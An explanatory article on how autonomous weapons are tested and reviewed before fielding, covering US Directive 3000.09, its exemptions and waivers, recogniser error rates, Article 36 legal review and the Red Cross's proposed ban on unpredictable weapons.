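# Testing and evaluating autonomous weapons before battlefield use

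## What autonomous weapons are and why testing them is hard

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without an operator intervening further. People still build it, decide where to send it and switch it on, but they don't choose the specific target it strikes. Reports of such weapons in combat are few and often disputed, so most of what is known about a new system before its first use comes from test and evaluation (T&E). T&E involves running the system under chosen conditions, measuring what it does and judging the results against its users' needs.

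### Who selects the target

The definition above comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. International talks have not produced an agreed definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

The plainest example of an autonomous weapon is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it detects a target and dives onto it. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for radar transmissions and attacks the transmitter without an operator choosing which one. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) counts it as arguably autonomous under the American definition, which would make autonomous weapons over thirty years old.

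Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning a person watches and can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A ship's close-in defence gun works this way. The crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, so the gun fires when its radar detects one, without waiting for an order, while a sailor stands by to stop the gun. It is still an autonomous weapon because the sailor can veto a target but does not choose it. The value of this veto is uncertain. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that operators may be unable to diagnose a machine's surprising behaviour quickly enough to prevent harm.

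A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. With a fire-and-forget missile, for example, the pilot chooses a tank, fires and turns away, and the missile steers itself to the target. Some of these missiles lock on only after launch, so the seeker finds an object by itself. The Department of Defense still calls them semi-autonomous, as long as crews use them with tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only what the operator selected.

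The phrase "specific target group" is also hard to apply. It covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking something an operator selected.

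Writers often express the same distinctions as a human "in the loop" (semi-autonomous), "on the loop" (operator-supervised) or "out of the loop" (autonomous with no supervision). The category depends on the operator's role and has little to do with technical sophistication. The American company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can run a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each strike. Used that way, the drone is semi-autonomous. Outsiders often cannot tell which way an army used a weapon. After a 2021 UN report on the war in Libya, some analysts concluded that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating forces autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this. A change of policy or of a software setting can move a weapon from one category to another with no change to the hardware, and testers may learn little about the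 new mode from tests of the old one.

### Autonomy is not machine learning

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes autonomy, the delegation of a task to a machine, from AI, which is one means of doing the task, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Machine learning is a kind of AI in which software learns patterns from example data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

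A weapon can have autonomy or machine learning without the other. A munition that homes on radars could compare each signal with a stored list of enemy transmitters, using a rule that an engineer wrote by hand. It would be autonomous but use no machine learning. The quadcopters that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 carried computer vision that could identify targets and adjust the flight path after the radio link failed, but according to Just Security, operators still selected the final targets on their screens. The distinction matters for testing because delegating decisions to a weapon removes the person who used to cope with the unexpected, while machine learning removes the written rules that an inspector could read.

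### From design to fielding

Suppose an army wants a drone that hunts armoured vehicles. Before launch, a commander draws a box on a map and sets a time limit. The drone flies to the box and searches it with a camera. A recogniser, trained by machine learning on thousands of labelled photographs, scores each object on how closely it resembles an enemy armoured vehicle. If the score passes a threshold, and hand-written software checks confirm that the object is inside the box and that time remains, the drone dives and explodes. Nobody approves the individual strike, because enemy jamming may cut the drone's radio. The drone is an autonomous weapon because its operators have specified only a general class of target, enemy armoured vehicles, and have not picked out a particular group of them.

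Work begins with a specification, a list of what the drone must do. It might require the drone never to dive on anything outside the box, and to recognise a tank in daylight from two kilometres. Verification checks that the drone meets the specification. Validation checks that a drone that meets it does the job the army wanted. If the specification mentions only tanks in open fields and the enemy parks under trees, the drone may pass every verification check and still be useless. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or impossible to test.

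Engineers do developmental testing during design and construction to find faults and check that the system meets its requirements. They test the parts first. Suppose they show the recogniser pictures containing 100 enemy vehicles, and it flags 120 objects, 90 of which are enemy vehicles. Its recall, the share of real targets it found, is 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent. Its precision, the share of its flags that were right, is 90 out of 120, or 75 per cent. The 10 missed vehicles are lost opportunities, but the 30 wrong flags are tractors, buses or friendly trucks that a drone in service might attack.

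The choice of test images matters as much as the score, because a recogniser can do well on images like those it learned from and badly on others. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for the later stages of testing, therefore tells testers to keep an independent dataset that shares no items with the developers' datasets and that the developers never receive. Some of it should come from conditions absent from the training data.

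A drone can fail even when each of its parts works well alone. The camera, recogniser, navigation and flight controls pass data to one another, and a small delay or some noise in one can grow as it passes through the rest. For example, a recogniser that works well on sharp photographs may get only blurred ones when the drone dives. So after testing the parts, engineers test the assembled drone in simulation and in flight.

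Operational testing then puts production-like drones in the hands of their intended users under realistic combat conditions. Ordinary soldiers, not the company's engineers, plan the missions and launch the drones, while other soldiers play the enemy, hide vehicles and jam radios. Testers want to know whether a unit can accomplish its mission with the drone, whether soldiers can keep it working, and whether it survives what the enemy does to it. The Department of Defense's manual adds questions specific to autonomy, among them how often the system did something nobody intended, and how well users can predict its actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was built for. (Good answers may still not be enough for soldiers to trust it, as the researchers Heather Roff and David Danks argue.)

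Fielding is when the army makes the drone available for operational use rather than for tests, exercises or experiments. Programmes traditionally ran the stages of testing in strict sequence, but the Department of Defense now wants them to overlap and to continue after fielding, because software updates may arrive weekly or even daily.

### Why methods for ordinary munitions fall short

Where an artillery shell lands depends on a few quantities, such as the charge, the angle of the barrel and the wind. Engineers can fire at some settings and use physics to calculate the results for others. The hunting drone's behaviour, by contrast, depends on everything in front of its camera, including light, rain, snow, vegetation, buildings, livestock, civilian traffic, friendly vehicles and the enemy's behaviour, and on how these combine. The guidebook puts the number of possible conditions and scenarios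 for an autonomous system in the billions to trillions.

Even twelve factors with only six settings each produce about 2.2 billion combinations (6¹²). A test range that flew ten drones a day would need roughly 600,000 years to try each combination once.

Most of those combinations presumably make no difference, and testers of every kind of weapon work from samples, but it is hard to know which combinations matter. No law of physics links how a recogniser performs on a dry road at noon to how it performs on a wet road at dusk, so a good result in one set of conditions is weaker evidence about similar conditions than it would be for a shell. Older weapons also relied on a person to deal with varied conditions. Testers could check that a guided missile flew where the gunner aimed it, and leave the gunner to notice if the target was a combine harvester rather than a tank. With the hunting drone,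 they have to test whether the weapon itself can notice this. It must also keep doing so after launch, since a road that held only military traffic at take-off may hold refugees an hour later.

Learned software is also hard to inspect. The rule that forbids an attack outside the box takes a few lines of code. An inspector can read that code and, if it is simple enough, prove that it meets the specification. The recogniser has no comparable lines to read, because its behaviour comes from a great many numerical settings that training adjusted until its answers matched the example photographs. The guidebook gives the example of a driverless vehicle that appears to recognise stop signs but in fact brakes for a certain shade of red. A test using only real stop signs would never expose the mistake. Training on the same data can also produce different models on different runs, so a retrained recogniser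 is to some extent a new component.

UNIDIR wrote in 2016 that nobody could produce formal proofs of how machine-learning systems behave. The field moves fast, so that statement may be out of date, but better proof methods would not remove a deeper obstacle. Nobody can write down, in terms a computer could check, what an enemy armoured vehicle looks like from every height, in every light and under every kind of camouflage. The army uses machine learning because it cannot write that description, and without one there is no standard of correct recognition to prove the system meets. Engineers can add hand-written limits, such as on where and when the weapon may attack, and check them thoroughly. Those limits restrict where and when a mistake can happen, but the weapon can still mistake another object for a tank within them.

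Machine learning is only partly to blame for this. Large hand-written programs can also be nearly impossible to analyse completely, as the guidebook acknowledges, but people can at least read their code and argue about it.

An enemy can also make test results misleading. Crews have long used decoys against guided missiles, but countermeasures against an autonomous weapon also change what a test score means. Suppose the hunting drone recognises 99 per cent of enemy vehicles in trials. An army could accept missing the remaining 1 per cent if the misses were random. But if an opponent discovers what the missed vehicles had in common, perhaps matting draped over the turret, it can put matting on all its vehicles, and the 99 per cent no longer predicts how the drone will perform in battle. Deceiving a fielded AI system in this way is called evasion. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with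 the data that developers use to train or test the system, so the fault is present before the first flight.

Testers should play the part of the enemy, but they have to guess how it would behave. The Department of Defense notes that realistic data on how adversaries would behave in a future conflict are unavailable, and that adversaries actively conceal their plans and mislead observers. Testers would also like a drone whose behaviour they can predict, but UNIDIR points out that a commander may not want it to act too predictably, because an opponent could then predict it as well.

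### Unintended engagement

The hunting drone can fail in many ways, such as crashing, getting lost or circling over a tank without recognising it. The army then loses a drone or a chance to hit a target. The most important failure is an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Examples are a drone that dives on an ambulance and one that hits a tank in a crowded market when the commander would not have accepted the civilian deaths.

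This can happen without a malfunction. In the market, the recogniser correctly identified the tank, the tank was inside the box, and time remained. The drone met its specification, but the specification was at fault because it left out the crowd. An engineer who counts only malfunctions would score that flight as a success, so testers have to compare what the drone did with what the commander intended, which is harder than counting malfunctions.

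The risk cannot be reduced to zero, because a drone that never attacks is useless. The Department of Defense's stated aim is to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. For the hunting drone, this trade-off depends largely on the recogniser's threshold. In the earlier example, the recogniser found 90 vehicles and wrongly flagged 30 other objects. With a higher threshold, it might find only 70 and wrongly flag 5. Tests can measure how many vehicles are missed and how many objects are wrongly flagged at each setting, but they cannot determine how many wrongly flagged buses are acceptable. The limit the army chooses applies to the whole fleet, because every drone carries the same recogniser and is liable to make the same mistake in the same conditions.

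## What US policy requires before development and before fielding

In the United States, a few senior officials decide how much of this risk is acceptable. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires three of them to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three to approve it again before fielding, unless the weapon is exempt. The department calls this senior review.

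The directive, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, is department policy rather than law, so the department can waive or rewrite it. Human Rights Watch points out in a critique of the 2023 version that the directive doesn't bind the Central Intelligence Agency. It also excludes mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office in charge of the policy, told reporters that other policies already govern cyber systems (DefenseScoop, 2023).

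### What testing has to show

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon within the directive's scope, even if exempt from senior review, must go through verification, validation, developmental testing and operational testing. Together with training and tactics, this evaluation must provide "sufficient confidence" of three things.

One requirement is that the weapon work as expected in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. In trials of the hunting drone, the soldiers playing the enemy would have to try whatever a real enemy could feasibly do, such as draping matting over turrets, setting out decoys and jamming radios.

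The weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. A hunting drone with a jammed radio cannot get that input, so it must break off when its time runs out or when the tank leaves the box. The 2012 version limited only the time. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted that version, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the added limit on area means the department cannot field weapons unbounded in time and geography. But the directive sets no maximum, so a very large box could be acceptable if the commander intended it.

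Finally, the weapon must be robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. The Department of Defense defines failure broadly, including problems caused by coding errors, lost communications, operators' mistakes, enemy decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A drone that attacks a decoy has failed under this definition even if every part worked as designed, so testers have grounds to count mistakes that a manufacturer might blame on the enemy or the user.

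Testers must also look for emergent behaviour, which nobody designed and which may appear only when the parts work together. They must test the weapon repeatedly against cyber attack and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is independent of the programmes that build weapons. For the largest programmes, and others that it chooses to oversee, it approves the operational test plans and evaluates whether the weapon has met the standards.

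### The two approvals

In the largest programmes, formal development begins with a decision called Milestone B. In others, it begins after a preliminary design review, once engineers have matured the technology and reduced its main risks. An army could therefore experiment with early versions of the hunting drone before any senior official had approved it.

The officials verify different things at the two stages:

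| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators appropriate levels of judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, tactics and training allow this, and allow careful and lawful use |
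| Time, area and bystanders | The design keeps attacks within the intended limits, or else stops them or consults the operator; design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures are in place, with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability, effectiveness and suitability under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Testing assesses these qualities, and has shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
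| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate; trained operators can readily understand the controls and switch functions on and off |
| AI principles (if the weapon uses AI) | Plans exist to follow the department's AI ethics principles | Use of the AI will follow them |
| Legal review | Preliminary review complete | Full review complete |

For the hunting drone, the first review would deal mainly with the design and the test plan. Officials would want to see how the box and the time limit work, how the recogniser's threshold and the choice of area protect buses and tractors, and how the army plans to test all this. At the second review, they would have test results. The list for the second review doesn't repeat the items on time, area and bystanders, but the general testing requirement still covers the limits on time and area.

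Neither list defines "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how the weapon operates. The phrase doesn't require a person to approve each strike. *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual US defence bill (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who describes the requirement as broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander who studies the terrain and sets the drone's operating area and time limit might therefore satisfy it. If so, testers need to find out whether commanders understand the drone well enough to choose that area sensibly.

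Before fielding, the officials must verify that testing assesses the drone's performance in a way "consistent with the potential consequences of unintended engagement". A drone with a large warhead presumably needs more thorough testing than one with a small warhead. Apart from rapid reprogramming, this requirement doesn't specify any result the drone has to achieve. The officials could approve a drone with a mediocre record if they judged the risk acceptable, or refuse one with a good record.

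The 2023 directive set up a working group that supports the officials and advises the armed services on whether a weapon needs review. Its members are government employees or serving military personnel from the three under secretaries' offices, the department's legal and AI offices, DOT&E and the Joint Staff. DOT&E can therefore advise on a review, but its director does not sign the approval.

### Exemptions and the waiver

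A weapon is exempt from senior review if its intended use falls into one of these groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that target equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that target equipment in order to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
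- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as radio jamming, against equipment.

A ship's close-in gun, for example, is exempt as a supervised defence of a crewed ship.

The directive's flow chart lists these exemptions as yes-or-no questions, along with whether an earlier approval already covers the weapon. If any answer is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process without senior review. For the hunting drone, every answer is no. Nobody has approved an earlier version, no operator selects its targets, and its warhead is lethal. It attacks rather than defending a base, a ship or a robot vehicle, and nobody can supervise it once the enemy jams its radio. The drone therefore needs both approvals, and if the officials refuse, the army cannot develop or field it.

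The same drones, with the same recogniser, would appear to be exempt if the army intended to use them to protect a convoy of robot lorries from enemy armoured vehicles, with an operator watching who could call off each dive. They would still be targeting equipment, since a tank counts as equipment even with a crew inside. Scharre notes that the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, which was new in 2023, does not require the attack to be sudden or massed. The 2023 version also dropped a requirement that people be at the same place as an exempt supervised weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned.

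The policy is less clear about a drone that can select its own targets but that the army promises to use only with an operator's approval. Scharre reads the 2023 text as requiring review of any weapon with an autonomous mode. The flow chart, however, exempts a weapon that is "only intended to be used" as semi-autonomous, which could cover a drone like Anduril's Altius. Commanders may not later switch an exempt weapon to autonomous use without specific approval. That rule is useful, but it depends on commanders obeying it, and the autonomous mode may not have been tested thoroughly if it was never meant to be used.

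Since 2023, the department's acquisition rules have had to include a step, both before formal development and before fielding, at which programmes record why a weapon is exempt from review. Scharre writes that there was no such step before, so a weapon could move through the process without anyone asking whether it needed review.

An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures later differ substantially from those approved. An army with approval to use a weapon against tanks in open country would probably need new approval to use it against supply lorries in towns. The directive doesn't define "substantially", so it's unclear when retraining a target recogniser, which engineers may do often, would require new reviews.

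If there is an urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews. The directive doesn't define urgent need or set a time limit on waivers. A waiver removes the senior approvals and their checklists but not the duty to test. However, it also removes the review in which senior officials would have had to look at the test results before fielding.

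The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and it must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the department expects the waiver to last. Basumallik and colleagues recommend a further notice whenever the department extends a waiver beyond that period, because a waiver could otherwise persist for years without attracting scrutiny.

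### "Sufficient confidence" and the missing number

The 2012 version of the directive required testing to "ensure" that weapons would function as anticipated. In 2023 the department changed this to "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. Human Rights Watch also considers it weaker, and reports that the phrase appears six times in the new text and never in the old one. It also objects that the new wording implies a weapon will be robust enough as long as the department carries out the listed measures. However, the new directive's section on testing still gives its purpose as "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.

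The new wording describes testing more accurately, because no affordable set of trials can ensure that the hunting drone will behave well in conditions that nobody tried. But the Department of Defense doesn't say how much confidence is sufficient. The directive sets no maximum rate of unintended engagements and no minimum reliability. It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and Scharre expected this to help settle how safe an autonomous weapon has to be.

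A single figure for all weapons would make little sense, because a stray burst from a ship's gun may fall into empty sea, while a drone that hits the wrong vehicle in a town may kill a busload of people. The department could still require each programme to set its own figure before testing begins, but the directive stops short of that. It calls for "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that don't use AI. For the parts that do, it calls for testable requirements that implement the department's AI principles. Those principles include reliability but set no figure for it.

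Raising the threshold of the hunting drone's recogniser would make the drone attack fewer buses but miss more tanks. The directive doesn't specify which setting the reviewing officials should accept, or whether they should reject the drone altogether. Unless the army had committed itself to a limit beforehand, the officials would choose one after seeing the results, perhaps under pressure to field the drone.

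Human Rights Watch also objects to the new definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target, while the 2023 definition covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that the department will no longer count a strike on a legitimate target as an unintended engagement if it also wrecks civilian infrastructure. A defence official replied that the department meant to broaden the definition. The fear seems overstated, since the 2023 definition explicitly includes unacceptable collateral damage, though it again leaves what counts as unacceptable to judgement.

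### What is known of the reviews

In 2019, seven years after the policy's first version, a Defense Department spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed senior review, according to Human Rights Watch. The Congressional Research Service explained that year that the United States was not known to be developing weapons of the relevant kind. But the acquisition process at that time had no step that made programmes consider whether they needed review, so some weapons may have escaped it.

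The department has disclosed little since then. In January 2023 an official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons. That September a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department was always evaluating which reviews potential systems needed, but could not discuss the process for any particular weapon. In June 2026 DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no official denial.

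Congress may know more than the public about the lethal autonomous weapons that the department has approved and deployed. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the defence act for fiscal year 2025 requires yearly reports to the defence committees on these weapons, including any that received a waiver, until the end of 2029.

Officials have defended the directive as a set of conditions for building autonomous weapons responsibly. According to Breaking Defense, Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that it does not prohibit any particular weapon. Before the 2023 reissue, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the senior review "incredibly rigorous". Human Rights Watch considers the lack of any prohibition a basic flaw. It wants a ban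 on weapons that target people and on weapons that operate without meaningful human control, whatever their test results.

That disagreement is about whether some weapons should exist, and better testing would not settle it. The complaint about secrecy is harder for the department to answer. Without a published record, outsiders cannot tell a rigorous review from a lax one or learn how much confidence officials have considered sufficient. The department could presumably publish the number of reviews, refusals and waivers without naming any weapon.

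### The 2026 order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The department must then review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before.

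The memorandum does not specify which parts of the directive to change, but it requires the update to be consistent with a general policy on military and intelligence AI. That policy could support either looser or stricter testing. One part calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", while another calls for rigorous testing and AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". If the department wrote that definition into the directive, testers of a drone built for daylight might also have to show how it performs at dusk.

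In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, credits the administration with treating both speed and safeguards as requirements. Nguyen urges Congress to write the revised weapons rules into law once the department issues them.

In a letter of 12 June to the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, questioned whether the 90-day deadline left time to analyse how changes might endanger American troops. He requested answers by 26 June to six questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, what protected civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether the department had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also asked whether the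 Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which leads much of the Pentagon's work on such weapons, had staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm during development, testing and fielding.

Gallego also asked how the department was guarding against adversaries who might manipulate a weapon to make it hit friendly troops or civilians, perhaps so that an ally would expel American forces. In tests against an adaptive enemy, the enemy is usually trying to survive. An enemy who wanted the hunting drone to strike a bus would behave differently, for example by making the bus look like an armoured vehicle, so testers would need separate trials for that.

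CSIS wants the update to extend the directive to the software that directs weapons. If the army moved the recogniser from the drone to a command system, that system would gather images from many sensors and send each drone to a target. CSIS argues that such software is selecting and engaging targets as the directive defines it, but that people still read the definition as applying to the drone or munition. A review of the drone alone would not cover the component most likely to pick the wrong target.

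The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. The department had published no update by early December, so as far as the public record shows, the January 2023 text is still in force. An unpublished change is possible, but the defence act for fiscal year 2024 would require the department to brief the congressional defence committees about it within 30 days.

Congress may also put some of these requirements into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that would codify the review process and set testing criteria, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which testers could use to see where their trials had failed to predict behaviour in service. A House draft would instead give the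 department a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force. The Senate draft doesn't directly address the waiver, and Basumallik and colleagues think it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. The annual defence act was still a bill on 8 December 2026, the date on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

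## Legal review and the rules of other states

Directive 3000.09 requires lawyers to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Most other countries have a similar duty under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in wars between states. The treaty doesn't mention testing, but a lawyer deciding whether the hunting drone is lawful has little evidence besides test results.

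### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of the protocol requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty covers imported weapons as well as domestic ones, so an army that bought the hunting drone abroad would need to do its own review rather than simply accept the seller's. It also covers new methods of warfare, which could include a new way of using an old drone.

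More than 170 states are parties, including China, Russia and the United Kingdom. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye are not. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty also binds these countries as customary law, the rules that states follow because they believe they are legally required to. In September 2026, Türkiye accepted a text on legal reviews at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Its delegate said that Türkiye was not thereby acknowledging settled customary rules, according to a UN transcript.

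Article 36 doesn't prescribe a method or a standard of proof. Each state reviews its own weapons, no outside body checks the result, and it doesn't have to publish anything.

The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. The Department of Defense has required these reviews since 1974, three years before states adopted the protocol. Its *Law of War Manual* lists three main questions for the lawyer: whether the weapon is calculated to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a class that a treaty bans. If the drone carries an ordinary warhead, only the second question is difficult. A weapon is inherently indiscriminate only if nobody could aim it at a military target in any realistic use. Article 36 also requires the reviewer to look for particular circumstances in which use would be unlawful. In practice the difference may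 be small, because American lawyers can recommend restrictions too, and the law on attacks applies to every launch whatever the review concluded.

### From test results to a legal opinion

A review begins with a description of how the army intends to use the weapon. Under the Red Cross's commentary on the protocol, reviewers judge a weapon by its normal, expected use and need not foresee every misuse. For example, the army might state that the hunting drone will attack enemy armoured vehicles in open farmland, in daylight, within an area no more than five kilometres across, for up to thirty minutes.

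The reviewer then considers distinction, the rule that attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and military objects from civilian ones. The drone looks for vehicles, not people, so the question is whether it can tell a tank, whose crew are lawful targets, from a bus, whose passengers are not. In the earlier example, the recogniser wrongly flagged 30 objects, and the reviewer would want to know what each of them was. Suppose 12 were friendly trucks and the other 18 were ambulances and civilian vehicles such as tractors and buses. Flagging a friendly truck is a serious fault, but only the 18 count here, because this rule protects civilians and not the attacker's own troops. An armoured ambulance counts even though it may look much like a troop carrier apart from the red cross on its side.

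Whether 18 false alarms is a high number depends on how many civilian vehicles were in the test. If there were 1,000, the recogniser wrongly flagged 1.8 per cent of them. If the army sent the drone to a staging area with 100 enemy armoured vehicles and 50 civilian ones, it would flag about 90 enemy vehicles and one civilian vehicle at the tested rates. On a main road with 10 enemy vehicles and 2,000 civilian ones, it would flag 9 enemy vehicles and 36 civilian ones. Four out of five potential targets there would be civilian, even though the recogniser's error rates are the same in both places. The lawyer can therefore learn little from a single precision score without an estimate of the traffic where the army plans to fight.

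The protocol prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, but it sets no permitted error rate. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that the drone meets this requirement at the staging area but not on the main road.

The law also requires an attacker to limit the drone's effects. Warhead trials show how far fragments fly. Flight trials show whether the drone ever dived outside the box or after its time ran out, including when testers jammed its navigation. They also show what happened to the live warhead if the drone found no target. A lawyer can use these fairly ordinary engineering results with little change.

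Proportionality is harder to assess. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The drone can't make that comparison, since it doesn't detect the crowd around a tank in a market. The commander has to make it at launch, for the whole box and half hour. So the reviewer also needs evidence from field trials of how often commanders correctly foresaw what the drone would attack and who would be nearby. If the results often surprised them, a smaller box or a shorter flight might help.

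Some legal duties may require abilities the drone lacks. Attackers must call off a strike if it becomes apparent that the target is protected, and they may not attack soldiers who are surrendering. A recogniser trained only on types of vehicle will not respond to a white flag on a turret. Testing can only confirm this problem, so the reviewer would have to decide whether limits on use would solve it or whether the drone needs a different design.

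The likely result is an approval with conditions, such as daylight, open farmland and no main roads. Suppose the army then asks to use the drone in snow, but every trial took place in summer. Whether that use is lawful depends partly on how often the drone would attack civilian vehicles in snow, which nobody knows. Engineers can't calculate the answer as they could for a shell, a problem that Roff and Danks treat more generally. There are no recorded mistakes in snow only because the drone was never flown in it. Without a factual basis for approving use in snow, the lawyer can exclude it from the approval, ask for winter trials or refuse.

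No trial reproduces a real war, so every legal review involves some extrapolation from tests. It would be unreasonable to demand new trials just because a drone tested over farmland will be used over similar farmland in the next province. But the engineers should be able to explain why the difference doesn't matter, and someone else should be able to check their explanation. A lawyer can therefore approve the drone's use roughly within its operating envelope, the range of conditions in which tests have shown its performance.

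Legal review depends on lawyers being involved before the trials. If testers record only hits and misses, nobody can later work out which of the objects the system wrongly flagged as targets were ambulances. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, recommends designing test requirements that make it possible to evaluate a system's compliance. Testers could presumably also turn some scenarios written for lawyers into trials. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reports that UNIDIR ran workshops during the September 2026 talks on a compendium of such scenarios, each a realistic combat situation with legal questions attached.

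### The Red Cross's case against unpredictable weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, thinks reviews by individual states are not enough. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

The ICRC's argument starts from the duties of the person who launches an attack. That person must direct the attack at a military objective, limit its effects, and judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. To do this, they need a reasonable idea of what the weapon will strike, where and when. Users of any autonomous weapon lack some of this knowledge, because the weapon chooses the specific target after launch. If they know too little, they can't make the judgements the law requires, and the attack is indiscriminate even if it hits a military objective. The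 ICRC concludes that states should expressly rule out weapons that leave users knowing too little, instead of letting each army decide the limit for itself.

Others reply that predictability depends on the setting as well as the weapon. A drone that behaves erratically in a city may be predictable over open sea, so a state should define where and how a weapon may be used, test it thoroughly under those conditions and forbid all other uses. The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched, takes this approach. Defenders of the approach can add that the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and that a broad ban on "unpredictable" weapons might exclude one that harms fewer civilians than the artillery an army would otherwise use.

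The two positions are closer than they look, because the ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons "designed or used" unpredictably and so also depends partly on the setting. Testing within defined uses is one way to show that a weapon falls outside the ban. The positions differ mainly on explanation and on trust in states. A recogniser might perform very well in a large, varied set of trials even though nobody can say why it flags what it flags. Those results would be acceptable under the reply, but the ICRC also wants users to be able to explain the weapon's effects. Trust matters because defined uses protect civilians only if the definition is narrow, the fighting stays within it and the commander obeys it, and under the reply the state that wants the weapon judges whether these conditions are met.

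The ICRC seems to have the better case on the second point, since an enemy has good reason to move the fighting outside the conditions an army has tested. Its demand on the first point may be too strong. Soldiers use plenty of equipment they couldn't explain, and a recogniser that often attacks buses endangers civilians even if its decisions can be explained well.

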